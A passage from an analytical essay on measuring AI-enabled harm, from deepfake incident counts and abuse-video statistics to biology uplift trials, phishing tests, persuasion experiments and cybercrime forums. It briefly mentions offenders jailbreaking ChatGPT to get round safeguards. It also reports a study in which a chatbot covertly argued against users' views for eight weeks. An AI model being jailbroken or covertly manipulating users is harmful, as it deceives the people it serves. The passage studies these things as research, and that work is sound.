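| Users at the end | Incidents per million users | Change in risk per user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30 | Tripled |
| 3 million | 10 | None |
| 6 million | 5 | Halved |

The researchers could not establish whether deepfake tools had become more dangerous per use or just more common, because they did not know which row was true. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their phases describe reporting in relation to the availability of tools rather than exposure-adjusted risk.

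An estimate of the total harm from AI's availability should include the effect of growth in the number of users, because wider access to the tools is one of the main ways AI could cause harm. The number missing from this estimate is the share of all incidents that reach the news.

The researchers tested that part of the problem on self-driving cars, for which better records exist. California requires companies that test such cars to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the monthly number of incidents in the database had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of official collision reports. When the researchers sorted the months into phases using each source, the two agreed 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. The database had no incidents in more than half the months, although the state recorded at least one collision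 every month.

Deepfake incidents are more numerous, so the database may track them better, but there is no official record to check this against. The test is a good reason to distrust the paper's estimates of various policies' effects. For example, the paper reports that a TikTok policy of August 2020 significantly reduced deepfake risk, but the database contained hardly any deepfake incidents at that time.

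Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should interpret such data and not leave the final judgment to a model. They also describe how quickly one weak claim spread. A post on the database's blog described deepfake fraud as "now a default business model", and four days later The Guardian ran a headline about fraud on an "industrial scale", attributing it to a "study".

### Can an increase be too large for reporting?

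A constant undercount leaves the growth rate in these series unchanged, but a shrinking one inflates it. People who cite the series often reply that nobody starts reporting 260 times as much. In a related argument about research priorities, Raza holds that deepfake researchers have neglected the harms that are actually growing. Raza says this mismatch is "not reducible to measurement bias" because private abuse and voice fraud are the harms that go uncounted. That is a fair point about how much harm exists, but it doesn't help establish the trend.

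Better reporting alone is very unlikely to explain the 265-fold rise in AI videos found by the IWF. If a body already finds a share r of all cases, better reporting can multiply its count by at most 1/r, so the IWF would have to have found less than 0.4 per cent of the videos within its reach in 2024. Its confirmed reports of all kinds rose by only 7 per cent, from 291,730 to 312,030 (The Star, *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025*, 2026), so its general effort can't have grown much. The technology was also very new in 2024. The IWF describes the first fully synthetic video its analysts saw, that year, as "more a choppy succession of photos than a proper video", so thousands of realistic ones were probably not yet in circulation.

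The number of AI abuse videos rose steeply, but the factor of 265 is much less certain because it rests on a starting figure of 13. If analysts had found one more collection of 100 videos in 2024, the increase would have been 30-fold. The evidence of growth also covers only videos, and the same hotline's count of AI still images fell by a third in the year the videos increased.

The argument fails for Japan, because more reporting alone could double the count if fewer than half of victims reported the offence at the start. That was almost certainly the case, since the offence embarrasses teenagers.

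British data on a similar offence show the same pattern. Children can use a service called Report Remove to ask the IWF to take down sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, 420 children's reports concerned images that the children believed were faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми* (2026). The monthly rate doubled, as it did in Japan. But use of the service as a whole is also growing. CEOP Education's *IWF Annual Report 2025* gives 1,894 submissions in 2025, up 66 per cent on the year before. Another year of such growth, with the same proportion of fakes, would produce about 330 reports of fakes in six months, so only the other 90 would suggest that fakes were becoming a larger share of reports. Similar increases in two countries with separate systems make a real rise more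 plausible, though teenagers in both had heard a great deal about deepfakes that winter, which may have made them more likely to report.

The limit does not help with the AI Incident Database. The database gathered 296 deepfake incidents worldwide in eight and a half years, while the FBI received 22,364 complaints mentioning AI through one agency's website in a single year. Even if only a tenth of those complaints involved a deepfake, the database would contain a tiny fraction of all cases, so more press interest could multiply its count many times.

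### Surveys, fixed samples and blind reclassification

A victim survey doesn't depend on whether victims report the crime, because researchers ask a random sample of people directly, as the Dutch survey on motorcycle theft did. A question about deepfakes should describe the act, as in "Has anyone made or shared a fake nude image of you in the past 12 months?", and keep the same wording every year. If it uses the words "deepfakes" or "AI", the answers will change as people learn those words.

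Surveys need to be large. If 2 per cent of pupils are victims in one year and 3 per cent in the next, researchers need about 3,800 pupils in each year to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise at the 5 per cent significance level. A difference-in-differences study that compares changes in two countries needs several times as many. Surveys also miss victims who don't know that an image of them exists, and they are of little use for measuring how much fraud involves AI, because victims can't tell whether the fraudster used it.

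Repeated sampling of websites controls for changes in search effort. Analysts would spend the same number of hours every month on a fixed list of sites, chosen at random from those they know, and keep this count separate from whatever they find by following leads. The list will gradually go out of date as offenders move to other sites, which will look like a fall in offending. Adding a new random sample each year, and reporting it separately, would show how much has moved, at least among sites that analysts can find. Neither sample would cover private groups.

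The third weakness, the decision about whether AI was involved, needs an audit. Researchers would draw a few hundred cases at random from each year, remove the dates, shuffle them and have the same people classify them all under one set of rules. If these reviewers label far more of the 2024 cases as AI than were originally labelled that way, part of the apparent growth came from a change in classification. The IWF already has a separate team of five that checks assessments for accuracy and consistency and could do this work.

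An audit is by far the cheapest of the three and the only one that can fill in data for past years. If the FBI still has the text of its old complaints, it could apply its AI category to a sample from every year since 2022, whereas a survey in 2027 can't recover what victims would have answered in 2022. The audit would give researchers a trend in how often victims mention AI, starting before ChatGPT's release. The FBI would still need other evidence, such as seized chat logs, to learn how often fraudsters used it.

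## Trials with harmless stand-ins and evidence from offenders, 2023–2026

A victim's complaint often can't show whether a fraudster used AI, but chat logs would show this directly. Hughes, Collier and Thomas argue in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) that research on AI and cybercrime needs more direct study of offenders. They write that much of the existing work consists of theory, laboratory demonstrations and case studies from security companies, which have an incentive to present a small experiment by criminals as a major trend. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues likewise argue in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) for uplift trials in which people carry out physical tasks, because models' scores on written tests may overstate how much the models help people in practice.

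### Evidence that can rule AI out

In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign who gets AI, so they don't need a comparison country or the assumption of parallel trends. They can run the trial before any crime has happened and repeat it with each new model. Offenders' conversations can show whether they use AI and what they use it for.

Trials and offenders' conversations can also rule out explanations that crime statistics leave open. Suppose reports of an offence jump after a company releases a new model. If a large trial finds that people do a harmless version of the offence no better with the model than without it, and offenders tell one another that the model is useless, the model probably didn't cause the jump. The rise of a quarter in reported attacks on servers within days of ChatGPT's release is an obvious case to check this way. In the gun dispute, the National Research Council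 panel similarly recommended asking criminals whether the laws had changed their behaviour.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks that summer, the participants worked without human guidance on five harmless laboratory tasks that required skills needed to make a virus. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

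Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI having any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about two and a half.

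The interval is so wide because few participants succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rate they found, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Across all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than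 the main result. The trial is decent evidence against a very large benefit from 2025 models, but it can't rule out a smaller one.

Participants' opinions would have been a poor substitute for the trial. Between the second and eighth weeks, people who had AI began to rate it as less helpful, while people who didn't have it grew more confident that it would have helped them. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

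*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reported very different results from a trial done on computers. Novices with AI beat novices without it on seven of eight sets of biology problems, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Yet the AI models often did better alone than when novices used them. Some of the shortfall in the laboratory may therefore come from how people used the models, which could change as users gain experience.

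### Phishing tests and consent

Phishing is easier to imitate than laboratory work, because a test email can lead to a harmless page. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) counted clicks on such emails:

| Who produced the email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Control emails | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with human corrections | 56% |

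AI multiplied the click rate by 4.5 compared with the control emails, but made no difference compared with a human expert. The marginal risk per email therefore depends on who would otherwise have written it. The paper adds that human experts would cost far more for a large audience, so AI might do most of its harm by letting fraudsters send more good emails, which a click rate can't measure.

Researchers who show phishing emails to volunteers instead of sending them to targets can't measure real clicks. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group judged how suspicious AI-written phishing emails looked, and another judged real ones from an industry archive. The researchers did not send the AI-written emails to their intended targets because of "substantial ethical concerns". The study can show that an email convinces a stranger, but the person whose details it contains might react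 differently.

### From a trial to a loss

Even a perfect phishing trial leaves out most of what determines the harm:

harm = attempts × success rate × damage per success

A trial helps estimate only the success rate. In the invented figures below, a trial would find that AI triples this rate in every row after the first, but monthly harm varies by a factor of fifteen.

| Situation | Emails sent | Success rate | Loss per victim | Total loss |
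|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| AI changes only the success rate | 1,000,000 | 0.03% | $2,000 | $600,000 |
| AI also makes emails cheaper to send | 5,000,000 | 0.03% | $2,000 | $3,000,000 |
| The extra victims have less money | 1,000,000 | 0.03% | $1,000 | $300,000 |
| The gang can launder only $200,000 | 333,000 | 0.03% | $2,000 | $200,000 |

In the last row, the gang sends a third as many emails and steals no more than before. The terms can also affect one another, since more attempts can lower the success rate. Some romance scammers in Hughes and colleagues' study complained that people had grown more suspicious after seeing so much automated content.

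The trial's own success rate may not carry over to real offenders either. The differences push in both directions:

- Recruits. Hong and colleagues paid their participants by the hour. A determined offender would probably work harder, but many would-be offenders would give up sooner.
- Tasks. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did the steps separately. Someone starting from nothing would have to find the equipment and materials and join the steps together, and AI might help more or less with that than with the tasks in the trial.
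- Safeguards. The models had no filters, so the trial could overstate what the public versions offered. But it also barred participants from asking other people for help and from studying at home.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result also doesn't measure how often people try to make a virus, and no trial could measure how many want to.

### Persuasion in a paid conversation and in daily use

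Researchers studying persuasion have also measured whether people receive a message in the first place. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. Most trials measure only acceptance, because they pay people to have the conversation.

The largest comparison with human experts is of this type. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most conversations, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model or a human, and then rated their agreement again. A control group discussed a non-political topic.

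AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, who included four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. In a separate experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and canvassers by 6.6 pence.

The advantage came largely from volume. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human replies, it did no better than debaters who had trained against AI. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so someone using AI to deceive people would lose little persuasive power by letting it make things up.

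Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months. This fading matters a great deal for an election campaign that starts early, but little for fraud, because the victim has to believe the story only until the money has gone.

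Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when nobody asks for the argument. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, for eight weeks
- an ordinary chatbot
- an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation

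The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

The result doesn't contradict Hackenburg and colleagues, as the open conversation was again very persuasive. The two averages also leave open why the covert chatbot did so little. Its average effect is

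share of users who discuss the policy × effect on those users

If covert arguments were as powerful as the open conversation, but only one user in eleven raised the subject, the average effect would be 0.36/11, or 0.033. Covert persuasion could therefore be weak, or it could be strong but rarely used because few users raise the subject. If it is strong, it would have a larger average effect on a subject that people bring up every day. The threat is also narrow, because only someone who controls a chatbot that people already use can carry it out. A fraudster or a foreign agent normally has to start the conversation.

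Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that if every campaign and intelligence agency has access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. This counts against huge effects, but nobody would notice a one-point shift in an election result, because nobody knows what the result would have been without AI.

### What 97,895 forum threads contain

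To find discussion of AI among small-time cybercriminals, Hughes and colleagues searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts, for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model". They found 97,895 threads started between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Such counts are often much larger than the number of relevant threads, because a word like "model" has many other uses.

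A program sorted the threads into 122 topics, and the researchers identified 11 as being about AI. These topics never had more than 100 threads a month. But the program failed to assign 43.7 per cent of the threads on six boards devoted to AI to any topic, so it probably missed many relevant threads elsewhere.

The main findings come from two researchers' reading of 3,203 threads. Of these, 600 came from random samples, and an AI model had picked out the other 2,603 as being about "vibe coding", which means having AI write a program from a description in ordinary language. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 further discussions. About a fifth of the threads the model had picked were irrelevant. Studying only the threads it had picked would also have been misleading, because other uses of AI were far more common in the random samples.

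Skilled programmers on the forums used chatbots to save time on routine code, often for legal projects. Beginners gained little from them and kept using ready-made scripts. The researchers found no significant evidence of anyone succeeding with criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, despite the excitement about them. The apparent developers of one such product admitted that anyone could do as well by jailbreaking ChatGPT (tricking it into ignoring its safeguards). From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks usually stopped working within a week.

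Offenders had adopted AI mainly in schemes that already depended on volume, such as spam websites that earn advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. The forums also carried adverts for fake nudes, which one seller offered for $1 each in 2023. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking such prices, since effective safeguards should make the pictures harder to produce and therefore more expensive. But a fall in demand would lower the price, so researchers would also need to know how many pictures people bought.

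The researchers found no evidence that AI had caused a major disruption of cybercrime by the end of 2025. The University of Edinburgh's headline, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, goes further than this finding, since the study did find AI in use for fraud and harassment. Still, this patchy adoption is another reason to doubt that ChatGPT increased attacks within days of its release.

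The study covers only people who talk on forums open to anyone, so it leaves out invitation-only groups, larger criminal organisations and people who communicate privately. Someone with a profitable method has good reason not to post about it. The search also dropped every thread that began before November 2022, so it would miss a discussion of ChatGPT in an older thread about romance scams. Hughes and colleagues reply that a working method would normally lead to guides and tools for sale, and they found hardly any. This is a good argument about methods that beginners could buy, but it is weaker for a gang that doesn't want to share its methods.

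### What companies and agencies detect

AI companies have evidence about some of the people missing from the forums. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that the companies' security analyses indicate that criminals and state-associated groups use AI in cyber operations. Hughes and colleagues describe one such report, in which Anthropic said that groups involved in espionage had used its coding assistant to run ordinary hacking tools on a larger scale. They also cite a rebuttal suggesting that many of these attempts failed.

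Each source covers different offenders:

| Source | Covers | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Public forums | Hobbyists and small sellers | Private groups, large gangs, state hackers |
| AI companies | Users of their own services | Models that offenders run on their own computers, and what users did with the answers |
| Security companies | Attacks on their customers | Attacks they fail to detect, and often whether AI played a part |
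| Police and intelligence agencies | Cases serious enough to investigate | Most small offences |

The sources also have different interests. An AI company benefits from showing that it catches misuse, but has less reason to publicise what it missed. Reporting that spies chose its product can also serve as advertising. Security companies sell protection against the threats they describe. Agencies have budgets to defend and may keep their best evidence secret. Academics have leanings too. Hughes and colleagues call scenarios in which AI escapes and seizes infrastructure "effectively science fiction". They also acknowledge that their findings depend heavily on how they interpreted the posts. But other academics can apply for access to their data, while AI and security companies generally keep theirs closed.

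When a company improves its filter, it bans more accounts even if misuse has not increased, so a count of bans has the same weakness as a count of police reports. A ban also does not show what the user would have done without AI.

In both the forum study and Anthropic's report, however, offenders mostly used AI to do familiar things on a larger scale. The phishing test fits this pattern, since AI matched the experts' click rate at a lower cost. If this is right, AI has so far mainly increased the number of attempts, which uplift trials don't measure.

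The forum data also end a few weeks before the burst of sexualised images from Grok, and many of the people behind those images had probably never visited a cybercrime forum. Hughes and colleagues contrast Grok with the picture sellers, whose customers had to find and pay someone who could get round a model's safeguards. For hacking, the main change since the data end is that models have become more capable. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, and the models have improved much further since. Beginners who got little out of the chatbots of 2024 may get more out of these, but the forum data can't show whether they do. Hughes and colleagues say that a major innovation could spread in 2026.

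### No events in four years

For a harm that has not yet occurred, such as an epidemic that someone started with AI's help, there is no series to analyse. The absence of events still puts a limit on how common they can be. If they happen independently at an average rate of r a year, the probability of seeing none in T years is

e^(−r·T)

The probability of seeing no events equals 5 per cent when r·T is about 3, so the highest rate compatible with no events, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no catastrophes in the four years since ChatGPT's release, the rate could be as high as 3/4, or three every four years, so their absence rules out very little.

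The limit is even weaker if the risk has been growing. If only the models of the past year could give serious help, only that year counts, and the limit rises to 3 a year. The limit also rises if investigators might not discover that AI played a part. If they would discover it in only half of cases, four years count as two, and the limit is 1.5 a year.

The rule gives an upper limit, not a best guess. Suppose a type of attack used to happen once every 20 years on average, and AI has made it ten times as frequent, or once every two years. The chance of four years without an attack is still e^(−2), or about 14 per cent. A policymaker who took those four years as proof of safety would miss a tenfold increase in risk.

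Trials have the same limit, except that the sample is counted in people rather than years. If none of the 77 people with AI had completed the core laboratory tasks, the true success rate could still have been as high as 3/77, or about 4 per cent. At that rate, about 39 of every 1,000 people who tried would succeed.
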